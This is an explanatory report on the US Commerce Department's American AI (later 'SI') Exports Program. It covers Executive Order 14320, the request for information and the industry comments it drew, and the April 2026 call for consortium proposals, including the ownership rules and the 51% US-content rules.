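# The American AI Exports Program: how the US Commerce Department sought comments, called for consortia and chose them

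## What Commerce was ordered to build and what it asked the public

The American AI Exports Program promotes American artificial intelligence abroad. The US Department of Commerce runs it through the International Trade Administration (ITA), which helps US companies sell to foreign buyers. Companies form teams, called consortia, and each proposes a package of everything a buyer needs to use AI, from chips to finished software. Commerce then chooses which packages US officials will promote, which it calls designation. Designation is not a contract, an export license or a grant, and the consortium still has to find customers.

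Commerce documents from late 2026 have "American SI Exports Program" instead, with "SI" for "Super Intelligence". The Program is the same one.

### The order of July 2025

President Donald Trump set up the Program by Executive Order 14320, which he signed on 23 July 2025 and which was published in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025). The administration published its AI Action Plan, a broader strategy, at the same time. *Promoting the Stack*, by the think tank IAPS, quotes the plan's description of the order's purpose, which is for Commerce to gather proposals from industry and select some, and for the government's lending and development agencies then to help arrange "deals that meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". In the order, Trump stated the broader aim of spreading American AI,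 standards and governance models worldwide and making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to establish the Program, and had to consult the Secretary of State and the head of the White House science office (the Office of Science and Technology Policy) in doing so. The Secretary also had to issue a public call for proposals. The order has no separate date for that call, so Commerce could launch the Program on time in October 2025 and start taking proposals only in April 2026. Once a call was out, companies would have at most 90 days to answer it. When it comes to choosing among proposals, the Secretary of Commerce must also consult the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, though the decision remains with Commerce. (Later Commerce documents have "Secretary of War" for the Secretary of Defense. The office is the same.)

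Under section 3 of the order, every proposal must:

1. include a full-stack AI technology package;
2. identify the countries or regional blocs it is aimed at;
3. explain, at a high level, which entities will build, own and operate the data centers and associated infrastructure;
4. detail the federal incentives and support that the consortium wants;
5. comply with US export controls, outbound investment rules and end-user policies, which restrict who may receive American technology.

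Companies thus choose their own target markets. They may also request any federal support they want, but the order does not guarantee it, because the order is subject to available appropriations and creates no right enforceable in court.

"Stack" is the industry's word for the technologies that sit on top of one another to make a product work. A full-stack package has five layers. Suppose that a foreign hospital wants a system to help its doctors read chest X-rays:

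| Layer | What it covers | In the hospital's system |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and related infrastructure | Chips, servers, data center storage, cloud services, networking | The servers that store and process the scans |
| Data pipelines and labeling | Systems that collect data and mark it up for use | Software that gathers old scans on which doctors have marked the tumors |
| AI models | Trained models and the systems around them | The program that spots a likely tumor |
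| Security | Measures to protect the models and systems, including cybersecurity | Controls that keep intruders away from the scans and the model |
| Applications | Software for a specific use, such as education, healthcare or agriculture | The screen on which the doctor sees the result |

For the hardware layer only, a consortium must disclose whether and to what extent its products are made in US factories. The order sets no minimum share of American manufacturing.

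Trump also told other agencies to support the chosen packages with money and expertise. He assigned coordination to the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, an interagency body that the Secretary of State chairs. Among its members, the Export-Import Bank can offer direct loans and loan guarantees. The US International Development Finance Corporation can take equity stakes and sell political risk insurance, which pays out if, say, a foreign government seizes a project. The US Trade and Development Agency pays for feasibility studies. The order gives selected packages priority access to these tools, all of which existed before July 2025.

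### Promoting exports and licensing them

Two Commerce agencies handle AI exports, and a company preparing a proposal will probably deal with both. ITA promotes exports by organizing trade missions, introducing US companies to buyers and lobbying foreign governments on the companies' behalf. When the Program launched, Commerce said ITA would draw on its commercial service officers, who do this work in the United States and around the world, PYMNTS reported.

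The Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the rules on which technologies need a license to be exported and who may receive them. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes a rule, announced on 15 November 2026, that is meant to stop companies in restricted countries from using advanced American chips remotely through data centers in third countries. Those companies had been able to do so without importing the chips. Data centers in third countries are also a large part of what a consortium might want to sell. The order keeps the Bureau's rules in force for every proposal, so ITA's support for a package does not settle whether its chips may be exported or who may use them abroad.

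### The request for information

Commerce launched the Program on 21 October 2025, the last of the 90 days, during a federal government shutdown. The law firm Baker Botts, in *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, described plans for an export team drawn from several agencies and a website, AIexports.gov, to connect US companies with "trusted foreign buyers", with further details to follow. On 28 October, ITA published a request for information (RFI) in the Federal Register, asking the public how the Program should work.

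The RFI has 28 questions under nine headings, A to I. The headings cover the respondent's background, the technology stack, consortia, foreign markets, business models, federal support, national security rules, the evaluation of proposals and anything else respondents wanted to add. Anyone could answer as many or as few questions as they liked. Some are only requests for detail, but others show how much Trump's order had left for Commerce to decide.

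Membership was the most basic of these matters. Trump had called for "industry-led consortia" without defining the term. ITA asked what should make a company eligible and what should make a team eligible, suggesting a minimum number of members, a certain amount of US representation or the capacity to export every part of the stack. It also asked whether each team should have to name a lead company, how to handle changes of membership, and whether the government should have any role in forming teams. If a team had to supply all five layers from its own members, the few companies that already own most of the stack would have an advantage. A looser rule would let in smaller suppliers, but officials would then have to judge whether firms that had never worked together could deliver.

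The order is meant to spread technology of US origin, but a foreign government about to spend heavily on AI may well want a role for its own firms. ITA asked when, and on what conditions, a foreign company such as "a country's national champion" should be able to join a consortium. It also raised the possibility of a "trusted partner" program for foreign companies and countries, and asked what a partner would have to do to qualify and what it would get in return.

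Some buyers do not need the whole stack. A country with its own data centers has little use for new ones, but under the order every proposal must include all five layers. ITA asked whether it should encourage "modularity" in consortia. It did not define the word, which ordinarily means that a buyer can take the parts separately or swap one supplier's part for another's. In two later questions, ITA addressed the same problem from the supplier's side, asking whether a company outside a consortium could provide a good or service alongside it, and how open the Program should be to American AI companies that belong to no consortium.

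The companies were to name their own target markets, but ITA asked whether the government should have priorities too, and which countries or regions should come first. It also asked what a consortium would gain or lose by targeting a region instead of a single country, and how to assess a market. The only factor it gave as an example was existing energy infrastructure, which matters because data centers use a lot of electricity.

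The questions on federal support went beyond the loans, insurance and studies in the order. ITA listed other help it might give, including regulatory guidance, proposals for new laws, and assistance with permits and export licenses. It asked whether the existing tools would "have to change their normal operations" to suit full-stack packages. This is a real concern because the tools belong to different agencies, and a single package might need a loan for its servers and a feasibility study for its software. ITA also asked whether consortia should have to meet conditions beyond those already in law before getting support.

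In Question 24, a single line, Commerce asked about the tradeoffs of selecting more or fewer consortia. This may be the most important question for applicants, because the order offers *priority* access, which is worth less the more companies have it. With only a few consortia, ambassadors and lenders could concentrate their efforts, but the government would be picking winners in a fast-moving industry. Selecting many would give foreign buyers more choice but leave each consortium with less of officials' time.

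The remaining headings covered ownership and security. ITA asked whether to favor particular arrangements for building, owning and operating data centers, and what to require of partners outside the usual technology stack, such as power companies. It also asked how to use the Program to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from "countries of concern".

The first deadline for comments was 28 November, the day after Thanksgiving. On 7 November a set of industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council, asked for 15 more days, citing the breadth and complexity of the questions. Axios, in *Commerce extends Trump's AI exports program deadline* (2025), reported on 17 November that the deadline would move to 13 December, the full extension the groups had requested. The International Trade Administration (ITA) filed its official notice, *Request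 for Information; Extension of Comment Period* (2025), on 28 November, and the Federal Register published it on 1 December. ITA cited feedback about the "challenging timing of the RFI". People who followed the matter through trade associations or the press had eleven days' warning, but anyone who waited for the published notice learned of the extension only after the first deadline had passed.

The RFI's Federal Register page shows 238 comments received. The public may be able to read fewer, because agencies can withhold or redact submissions and ITA let companies file confidential versions alongside their public ones. Companies, trade associations and think tanks urged Commerce to adopt quite different designs for the program.

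Commerce issued a statement on 16 December 2025, three days after the comment period closed. Its next formal step was to announce the call for proposals on 16 March 2026, in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The International Trade Administration accepted proposals from 1 April to 30 June, the full 90 days that the order allowed.

### From "AI" to "SI"

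The change of name came from the White House. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked followers on his social network, Truth Social, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. On 29 September he signed an executive order on the new term, which the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). The official reason is that the old name undersells what the technology can now do.

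Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. The attorney Jennifer Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that they do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or historical documents. Statutes also still use the term "artificial intelligence". Anyone searching for the Program's records therefore has to try both names.

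Commerce quickly began using "SI" in place of "AI". The International Trade Administration (ITA)'s *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), dated 6 July, uses "American AI Exports Program" throughout. ITA last edited *National SI Center* (2026), its page on a planned export center, on 2 October, three days after Trump signed the order. The page's title has the new name, but its picture is still labeled "National AI Center". Press coverage in November used both names. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, used "SI" as Commerce did, while the Chinese financial news wire 财联社, in *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026), kept "AI" when it reported the same 33 selections and a new round of applications.

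Trump's order defines superintelligence by borrowing the existing legal definition of AI. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that humans have set. Researchers use the word for a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, usually in nearly every field. A program that recommends films would qualify under the order, as would the hospital's X-ray reader, so a consortium that offers such a reader under the "SI" name is not claiming that it is more intelligent than the hospital's doctors. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition to Congress, so the legal meaning could still change.

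### Dates

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14320 | Federal Register |
| 21 October 2025 | Commerce launches the Program on the last day allowed | PYMNTS |
| 28 October 2025 | ITA publishes the RFI | Federal Register |
| 28 November 2025 | First deadline for comments | Federal Register |
| 1 December 2025 | Notice of the extension appears | International Trade Administration |
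| 13 December 2025 | Comment period closes | International Trade Administration |
| 16 March 2026 | Commerce announces the call for proposals | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| 1 April to 30 June 2026 | ITA accepts proposals | International Trade Administration |
| 6 July 2026 | ITA reports 78 applications | International Trade Administration |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" | Dickey |
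| By 17 November 2026 | Commerce names the first 33 packages | 财联社 |
| 30 November 2026 | Second call opens, for specific export opportunities | 财联社 |

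## What companies and think tanks told Commerce

This section draws mainly on seven of the 238 comments in docket ITA-2025-0070, the public file for Commerce's request for information. Four are from trade associations, two from think tanks and one from a research center at New York University. None is from a company that makes chips, runs a cloud service or trains AI models. The seven comments show some of the arguments Commerce heard, but not how many commenters made each one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) also commented, and Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025) quotes their submissions.

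Commerce set the rules for proposals in April 2026, in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Some of the rules match what commenters had requested, though officials may already have had the same ideas.

### A complete package or separate parts

Trump's order requires every proposal to cover all five layers of the stack, from chips to applications. The best argument for this is that foreign competitors already sell complete systems. Mark Kennedy, who directs NYU's Wahba Initiative for Strategic Competition, warned in *America AI Exports Program Comments* (2025) that superior American technology will lose to ready-to-use "subsidized turnkey alternatives" if it takes longer to install. He argued that countries experience AI as one system, from electricity and internet connections to applications. A government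 with few engineers would presumably rather deal with one team than with five suppliers.

NFTC's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) took the opposing view that the full stack is the wrong export for some markets. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC), whose members are US businesses that trade and invest abroad, argued that a country can use American cloud services from a data center elsewhere, and that the United States already leads the world in exporting services. It added that a fixed package would be hard to sell against competitors who tailor theirs. The council wanted Commerce to publish what a system must do for each type of use and leave the choice of products and vendors open.

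Nearly every commenter liked "modularity", but NFTC and Kennedy were thinking of the buyer, while small software developers were thinking of the seller. Kennedy wanted each proposal to show which parts a country could replace, so that it could adopt some of them without getting locked in to one supplier. The developers' association, ACT | The App Association, asked Commerce in *ACT Comments to ITA re American AI Exports Program* (2025) to make clear that the consortium as a whole has to cover the stack, and that a member may supply a single part.

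The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), whose members include Google and Meta, asked that companies be allowed to join at one layer, and that a company able to supply all five be allowed to apply alone, without recruiting partners it doesn't need. In *AI Exports Program Comments* (2025), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for competition inside each consortium, with several providers for similar functions. That is hard to reconcile with CCIA's second request, because a company that applies alone has no competitors in its package.

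The International Trade Administration still requires "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that need no particular buyer, to cover all five layers, but a buyer may take only some of them. "On-demand" consortia, which companies form for a specific deal, need to cover only the layers in that deal, according to Mondaq's *US Launches Call for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*. These rules give buyers most of the choice that NFTC wanted for them.

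Commenters also wanted a broader definition of the stack, often one that would include their own members' products. SEMI (2025), the trade association for the chip supply chain, asked Commerce to count chipmaking technology, older types of chips, and energy and environmental control systems. CCIA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked it to include devices that run AI themselves, such as robots, industrial sensors and cars. NFTC listed backup generators, switchgear, cooling equipment and software for laying out data centers. Kennedy, who does not represent member companies, wanted fiber and undersea cables included because the rest of the stack is useless without a connection. In response, ITA promised to interpret the layers "expansively", and it lets applicants describe energy and telecommunications plans.

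### How much has to be American

None of the seven asked for a high minimum share of American content, although the Program's purpose is to spread technology of US origin. NFTC wanted the Program to increase demand for American chips, but pointed out that the United States cannot make every component of a data center. Since American data centers use imported parts, the council saw no reason to forbid them in data centers abroad. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted a greater role for US manufacturers, but said content requirements should be "limited – if incorporated at all" when Commerce decides who is eligible.

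Foreign companies were a bigger subject. NFTC argued on practical grounds for including national champions, the leading technology companies of the buyer's own country. It said that champions with no work in a package would probably lobby against it, and their government might end up with a supplier that Washington trusts less. But the council supported including them only if their place in a consortium did not become a barrier to other American products.

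The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was also interested in companies from third countries. A Japanese firm, for example, may know the ministries and local contractors in a market where no American firm has worked, and it might bring Japanese development finance. OpenAI went further than either in a proposal, quoted by Washington Technology, for consortia that would give foreign partners a stake in the American stack and American companies "a stake in the success of foreign national champions".

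*American AI Exports Program* (2025), from the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), was the most cautious submission on ownership. FDD welcomed allies and wanted Israeli security technology in the American stack from the start. But it worried about hidden Chinese influence, including through "golden shares", usually small holdings that carry special powers over a company. It therefore wanted strict disclosure rules, and possibly exclusion, for any company, American or foreign, in which an investor controlled by a foreign adversary holds 10% or more. The threshold would be 5% in sectors such as healthcare and defense.

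The two sides disagree less about admitting foreign companies than about how to recognize a safe partner. Kennedy would admit any allied or partner-country company that meets standards for cybersecurity, auditing and export-control compliance. FDD would look at who owns the company, because it worries about what the owners could make it do later. For example, a South Korean company with excellent security could pass Kennedy's test, but if a Chinese state fund held 12% of its shares, it would be over FDD's threshold.

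The International Trade Administration decided to presume that hardware is American enough if 51% of its value is US content. It also let foreign companies join, but a foreign company can be the main hardware supplier or provide the AI model only by exception, as a "National Champion Enterprise" in a package for its home country.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation suggested that the United States and France work together in countries where China is gaining influence, to promote the models that the American chip company Nvidia developed with the French AI company Mistral (Omaar 2025). Because of that last limit, Mistral could not be a National Champion Enterprise in those countries. But the plan might still work because the models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. ITA accepts a foreign company's open-weight model if a majority US-owned company deploys,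 secures and supports it, unless the model comes from a country of concern.

### Which countries come first

FDD wanted to start with close allies that have something to offer in return. Ukrainian companies have tested AI systems in battle and Israeli ones have combat-proven technology, while Japan and South Korea could share surveillance and reconnaissance tools with US forces. FDD would also rank buyers by how well they protect technology, because China already smuggles components through neighboring countries and a careless buyer could become another route. Officials would look at whether a country tracks Chinese investment in its AI industry and follows US export controls, and at how it screens foreign students and secures its campuses.

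CCIA took nearly the opposite view, that American AI should be present in every market. It listed advanced economies such as the EU, Japan and Taiwan, then fast-growing hubs such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, then emerging markets in Africa and the Americas. It argued that companies need a large customer base to pay for research, and that Chinese suppliers will set the standards in any market Americans leave alone. As a precedent, NFTC cited the ground American and European telecommunications companies lost in poorer countries after China targeted those markets with infrastructure investment.

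The main question is whether the greater danger is American technology leaking to China or Chinese technology filling the gap. The answer may differ by country. The Gulf is a good test because CCIA named the Emirates as a promising hub, while FDD named the Gulf as a region where Chinese AI investments help to modernize China's military. NFTC offered a partial solution, saying that every country should be a priority for American cloud services, even if not every country is a priority for a data center. Selling cloud services keeps the chips out of the buyer's country, but it doesn't determine who uses them, because customers can reach a cloud service from almost anywhere.

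Omaar asked where the government's help would make a difference. AWS, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI already have large deals abroad that they made on their own. Omaar wanted the Program to concentrate on two groups of countries: those that companies want to enter but can't because of financing gaps, risk or regulatory delays, and those that matter to US security even if companies have no plans there.

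Kennedy recommended something like starting with countries that serve both the trade and security goals, calling markets especially attractive where security, supply chains and plentiful energy come together. Omaar disagreed. Suppose officials score countries from 0 to 10 on each goal. A country that gets 5 for trade and 5 for security has a total of 10. Two other countries, one with 9 for trade and 0 for security and the other with 0 for trade and 9 for security, have a combined total of 18. The pair is the better choice as long as helping both costs less than 1.8 times as much as helping the one. Omaar does not mention this condition.

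Omaar also wanted countries buying through the program to keep their markets open to American companies and not favor domestic ones as a condition of taking part, though they could set their own rules for AI. CCIA would instead give priority to countries that were working to address their trade barriers, without automatically ruling out the rest.

The International Trade Administration named no priority countries. Companies choose their markets, and a proposal is generally stronger if demand is proven and if US support could sway a buyer who might otherwise choose technology from a country of concern.

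### Licenses, loans and diplomacy

Kennedy's first priority was fast, predictable finance. He suggested that agencies offer a menu of standard loans and guarantees instead of negotiating each one from scratch, and he predicted that the Program would fail if they could not match the speed of subsidized competitors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted Congress to renew the legal authority of the US International Development Finance Corporation, which was supposed to be one of the Program's main funders. That authority had expired in October 2025.

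NFTC made the most specific proposal, a "U.S. AI Stack Vendor List". The Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation each run similar checks on the companies they fund, and each has its own policy mandate. Under the council's plan, Commerce would instead vet the suppliers in each layer of the stack once. Applicants for finance could then count purchases from listed suppliers toward the lenders' requirements for American content. A small company that makes software for laying out data centers, for example, would benefit without dealing with either lender.

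NFTC considered licenses just as important. A customer unsure whether a license will come through may design the American parts out of its system, and then the sale is lost even if the license arrives. The council wanted a fast track for buyers that officials have already vetted, and SEMI also asked for quicker licensing. The weak point of a fast track is the vetting, because it would also speed up sales to any buyer approved by mistake.

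Other commenters needed diplomatic help more than financing. ACT said its members can't afford to build servers in every country that requires companies to store data locally, so those laws shut them out. Washington Technology reports that Anthropic called unclear foreign copyright rules on text and data mining a "key barrier" and wanted Commerce to work out a shared framework with partner governments. CCIA proposed mutual recognition agreements, under which a product that passes its tests in one country doesn't have to repeat them in another.

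These priorities can be reconciled because they apply to different places. CCIA suggested help with regulations in Japan, South Korea and the EU, where infrastructure is plentiful but the rules are complicated. It suggested loans and public-private partnerships for Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, where capital is scarce.

OpenAI and Omaar also disagreed over what the diplomats should say. According to Washington Technology, OpenAI's submission contrasted a "democratic" American stack with a surveillance-heavy Chinese one and predicted that every country will end up using one or the other. Omaar thought this kind of pitch was counterproductive, because countries choose partners for capital, capability, reliability and security, and telling a government that it must buy from either America or China gives it a reason to build its own system.

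The International Trade Administration offered priority consideration in license reviews, introductions to foreign officials and referrals to federal lenders, but it did not guarantee a license, a loan or a sale.

### Security conditions

FDD wanted high cyber and physical security standards for every exporter. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, would set them and revise them as threats changed. The standards would also cover the systems around a data center, including those of outside contractors, because Chinese hackers have attacked such systems.

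CCIA also wanted strong cybersecurity, but it opposed building continuous location tracking or remote "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip from a distance, into the chips. It argued that these controls would raise costs and erode customers' trust, and that buyers would turn to suppliers whose chips didn't have them. A foreign hospital, for example, has good reason not to depend on a machine that someone in another country can turn off. None of the seven submissions asked for such controls, although they could help locate or disable smuggled chips.

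CCIA preferred to check the buyers. It pointed to the existing Validated End-User framework, under which the Bureau of Industry and Security approves certain recipients in advance, with closer oversight where the risk of diversion is highest. This is less intrusive, but advance approval can't show where a chip goes two years later. Finding that out depends on enforcement, and CCIA also asked for more resources for the Bureau.

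Small companies worried about the paperwork. ACT asked for compliance rules that reflect a company's size and the actual risk, so that a ten-person developer wouldn't need a legal department like a large cloud company's. Risk seems the better measure, because if FDD is right that hackers go after contractors, the smallest supplier in a package may be the easiest way in. NFTC proposed that the government train start-ups and new exporters in export controls and sanctions, which would help them comply without lowering the standard.

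The International Trade Administration requires every consortium to describe its security measures and the standards they meet, but does not prescribe a single standard.

### Few consortia or many

Kennedy gave the most direct answer to Commerce's question about how many consortia to choose, saying that too few would concentrate the market and make the Program less adaptable. Kennedy said that more consortia would increase competition and resilience, provided that the security and performance standards stayed clear and enforceable. None of the seven argued for a short list, even though officials could then give each consortium more time.

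Most commenters cared less about the number of consortia than about who would control them. AWS told Commerce that US cloud providers were "well-positioned to serve as lead entities", Washington Technology reports. Cloud companies already connect chips, models and applications for customers worldwide. But Kennedy urged Commerce not to imply that any part of the industry, whether chips, cloud, models or telecommunications, is the natural leader, and to judge a lead company by its governance and record of delivery. ACT feared rules that only the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, could meet. Its members make specialized applications, data labeling systems and security features, all of which a full stack needs, but few of them could build a data center.

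Omaar worried more broadly that every foreign deal could end up having to go through the Program, which would slow down exports that were going well without it.

CCIA raised the problem that, with a long list, two consortia may want the same foreign contract. An embassy can't credibly tell a minister that both are the best choice. Commerce's advocacy policy already has a neutral procedure for such cases, and CCIA asked whether Commerce would apply it here or change it to suit consortia. It also wanted a means of redress for American companies that belong to no consortium but compete for the same work.

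The International Trade Administration set no limit, and undertook to designate every proposal that it finds to be in the national interest.

### Narrower requests

ITA also settled several narrower points in the call, in some cases simply by not adopting a rule.

| Request | Who made it | Outcome in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Let a single company apply alone | CCIA | Probably met. There is no minimum number of members, and one member may cover several layers |
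| Let members supply only one part of the stack | ACT, CCIA | Met |
| Certify "trusted partners" abroad | CCIA, U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Kennedy | Not met. Foreign companies can join, but without a special status that speeds things up |
| Act on adversary-controlled stakes of 10%, or 5% in sensitive sectors | FDD | Mostly not met. The bar for members is a majority stake, though the wording for owners of AI models is stricter |
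| Vet suppliers once for all federal lenders | NFTC | Not met. Each lender keeps its own standards |
| No tracking devices or kill switches in chips | CCIA | Met, in that applicants do not have to offer them |
| Security standards set by NIST | FDD | Partly met. NIST's frameworks are the reference, but comparable ones are acceptable |
| Lighter compliance for small companies | ACT | Not met. Proposals have the same required contents whatever the size of the members |
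| Redress for companies outside the consortia | CCIA | Partly met. Commerce may support them, but they have no right to it |

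## How to put together an eligible proposal

Companies that wanted to form pre-set consortia had to apply through an online portal by 5 p.m. Eastern time on 30 June 2026. The Federal Register (2026) published the official text of the call on 10 April. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* page labels this "Round 1", so another call for pre-set consortia may follow, perhaps with different rules. Much of an applicant's work is finding out who owns its suppliers and where their hardware was made.

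### The anchor member and the team

The anchor member files the proposal and is the Program's only point of contact. Under the International Trade Administration's rules, it must meet three conditions:

1. It affirms that it has supplied products or services internationally and can manage delivery in several countries.
2. It is a US company, under federal or state law, with its principal place of business in the United States. The US subsidiary of a foreign parent does not qualify.
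3. It is not incorporated or based in a country of concern, and no such country, or company or citizen of one, holds a majority of its shares or votes.

The first condition is a self-declaration. The second rules out the American arm of a Korean electronics company, however many people it employs in Texas, though it could still join as an ordinary member. The third covers cases the second misses, such as a Delaware company with no foreign parent in which two Russian citizens hold 60% of the shares.

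The six countries of concern are Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela (while Nicolás Maduro's regime is in power) and China (including Hong Kong and Macau). AGORA's copy of the act, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025), and Counsel Stack's copy of the resulting statute, *50 U.S.C. § 4589*, give the same list. Applicants should check it themselves, because the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) names only China, Hong Kong and Macau, and an applicant who relied on that could miss a Russian owner.

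Read literally, the ownership rule shuts out a California start-up if its founder, a Chinese citizen with a green card, holds most of its shares. Section 8521 counts green-card holders as US persons, but the call uses only that section's definition of "country of concern".

The rest of the team can take any legal form and be any size, and a company may belong to several consortia at once. But for each layer, the company that provides the most by value must be a member. Applicants measure goods at their ex-factory price, which leaves out shipping, and services at their contract value. If one company supplies $8 million of hospital applications and two others supply $3 million each, only the first has to join.

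Applicants may still have to name the other two. In one part of the call, ITA says applicants don't have to identify subcontractors outside the consortium unless their names are needed to calculate US hardware content. But in another part, it asks applicants to describe the two largest providers after the members in the hardware, data and application layers, so it is safer to name them.

Members should also have agreed to take part. The Department of Commerce says in its *FAQs* that it expects agreements to be in place, and it encourages anchor members to describe them or include other evidence.

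Salesforce's package, one of those Commerce chose in November, shows how a software company can fill the layers. It runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, and Informatica handles data governance, Stan reports. The AI agents use Salesforce's own xGen models and models from other companies.

### Ownership, layer by layer

| Layer | Main rule |
|---|---|
| Hardware and related infrastructure | 51% US content creates a presumption in the applicant's favor. A foreign company can be the largest provider only by exception |
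| Data, security and applications | Members may be foreign, but not from a country of concern or majority-owned from one |
| AI models | US persons or companies must own and control at least 51% of the model's owner. Open-weight models have another route |

For data, security and applications there is no minimum American share. A German company could supply the whole security layer.

The ban on companies from countries of concern applies to the whole package, including members, subcontractors and local implementation partners (the companies that install, maintain or provide training on a system in the buyer's country). The anchor member must therefore check companies that it may never have to name. A Brazilian installer with a Chinese owner holding a 55% stake would make the package ineligible.

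A company that is from a country of concern, or majority-owned from one, can't be a consortium member or a subcontractor. But ITA also requires applicants to disclose any hardware-layer product or service from such a company, "whether a consortium member or not". This requirement probably matters for suppliers further back, such as a Chinese factory whose power supplies end up in an American server. ITA does not define "subcontractor", so it is hard to tell which suppliers applicants need only disclose and which are forbidden. The law firm Pillsbury advises applicants to review their supply chains for Chinese companies, which have a large share of the world hardware market.

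### The 51% test

US content is the share of a product's value that comes from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and related services. A server from an American brand may have little US content if a factory in Mexico assembles it around Taiwanese chips. It is less clear whether design work done in California counts when a factory in Taiwan makes the chip, because the definition counts services only if they are associated with the manufacturing.

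Here is an invented example, a package with $100 million of hardware:

| Hardware | Value | US content | US value | US value if networking has only 20% US content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $60 million | 40% | $24 million | $24 million |
| Networking | $25 million | 80% | $20 million | $5 million |
| Storage | $15 million | 60% | $9 million | $9 million |
| Total | $100 million | 53% | $53 million | $38 million |

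The original package meets the presumption with 53%. A simple average of the three percentages would wrongly give 60%, because it ignores how much of the money goes on servers. With the other networking equipment, the share falls to 38%, which is $13 million short, and even all-American storage would add only $6 million. To close the gap, the consortium could find networking equipment with 72% US content, or servers with about 62%.

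If a proposal falls below the hardware threshold, the consequences depend on which part of the call officials follow. ITA lists the hardware rule among those "also required", unless officials make a case-by-case exception, as they can for National Champion Enterprises. Later in the call, ITA says that a proposal below the threshold is "not automatically disqualified" and reserves the right to ask the applicant for adjustments.

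Pillsbury reads the 51% as something a proposal must demonstrate, subject to the exception for foreign champions. Cassidy Levy describes it only as a presumption. If every company in the 38% consortium is American, the proposal fails on Pillsbury's reading, because there is no foreign champion to justify an exception. On Cassidy Levy's reading, the consortium cannot rely on the presumption but can still argue that its package is in the national interest.

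The softer reading fits the text better. A presumption is normally one way of passing a test, and ITA doesn't limit the "not automatically disqualified" passage to packages with foreign champions. There is also a precedent in ITA's ordinary work. According to an older page from the U.S. Commercial Service, ITA's network of trade officers, exporters who couldn't show majority US content could ask for a review in "extraordinary circumstances". Still, an applicant should reach 51% if it can do so at a reasonable cost, and otherwise explain in the proposal why it can't.

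Cloud services are a bigger problem for the arithmetic. The call includes them in the hardware layer, but it applies the test to the "hardware portion" of a proposal and defines US content in terms of manufacturing. Nobody manufactures a cloud subscription. Suppose the consortium in the example adds $50 million of cloud services, run from American data centers, to its original package. There are at least three ways to count them:

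- Leave them out, and the share stays at 53%.
- Treat them as entirely American, and it rises to 69%.
- Include their price but credit them with no US manufacturing, and it falls to 35%.

The Department of Commerce's program page leaves cloud services out of the hardware layer, which favors the first method. But that page is a summary, and it adds data centers and cooling systems, which the call does not mention by name. If the cost of a data center building also counts, local concrete and labor could bring a package below 51% even when most of its equipment is American.

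The Department of Commerce does not address the 51% test, cloud services or open-weight models in its published answers. An applicant can email the Program's staff. If they don't reply, the applicant should calculate the share of US content with and without cloud services and show both calculations. ITA asks for "reasonable efforts" to demonstrate US content, and the calculations let a reviewer see which assumptions affect the result.

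### Choosing the AI model

For an ordinary model, the ownership test applies to whoever owns the intellectual property. US persons or companies must own and control at least 51% of that owner, and no country of concern, or company or citizen of one, may own or control it through "a voting or ownership interest".

The rule for models omits the word "majority", which appears in the rules for the other layers. On the strictest reading, a single Chinese-owned share would disqualify a model's owner, and hardly any listed company could be sure of passing. ITA more likely means Chinese control, but a lab with a 20% Chinese investor should ask ITA before applying.

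Open-weight models can meet the 51% requirement in another way. A European company with mostly European shareholders and no owners from countries of concern would fail only the 51% requirement. Its open-weight model is still eligible if a majority US-owned company, also free of ownership or control from a country of concern, handles the deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security and support that the package needs. Hosting the model on American servers would not be enough if the European developer did the fine-tuning and customer support.

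The model's developer may not have to join the consortium. If the model is free to download, the American company does the paid work in that layer and is therefore its largest provider by value.

Including a Chinese open-weight model makes a proposal ineligible, whatever the American company does. ITA will not designate "any consortium with open-weight models" from a developer that is incorporated or based in a country of concern, or majority-owned by parties from one. The rule applies to the whole consortium, so one Chinese open-weight model in a catalog of 30 would disqualify the proposal. Companies that let customers choose among outside models therefore need to check every model they offer.

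ITA does not mention models that American companies make by training Chinese models further. An applicant should assume that the ban applies to them, since a Chinese company developed the original weights.

### National Champion Enterprises

A foreign company can be the largest hardware provider, or provide the AI model, only as a National Champion Enterprise. After the usual consultation with other departments, the Secretary of Commerce must find that the package and the foreign company's part in it advance the US national interest. ITA reserves this for "exceptional cases".

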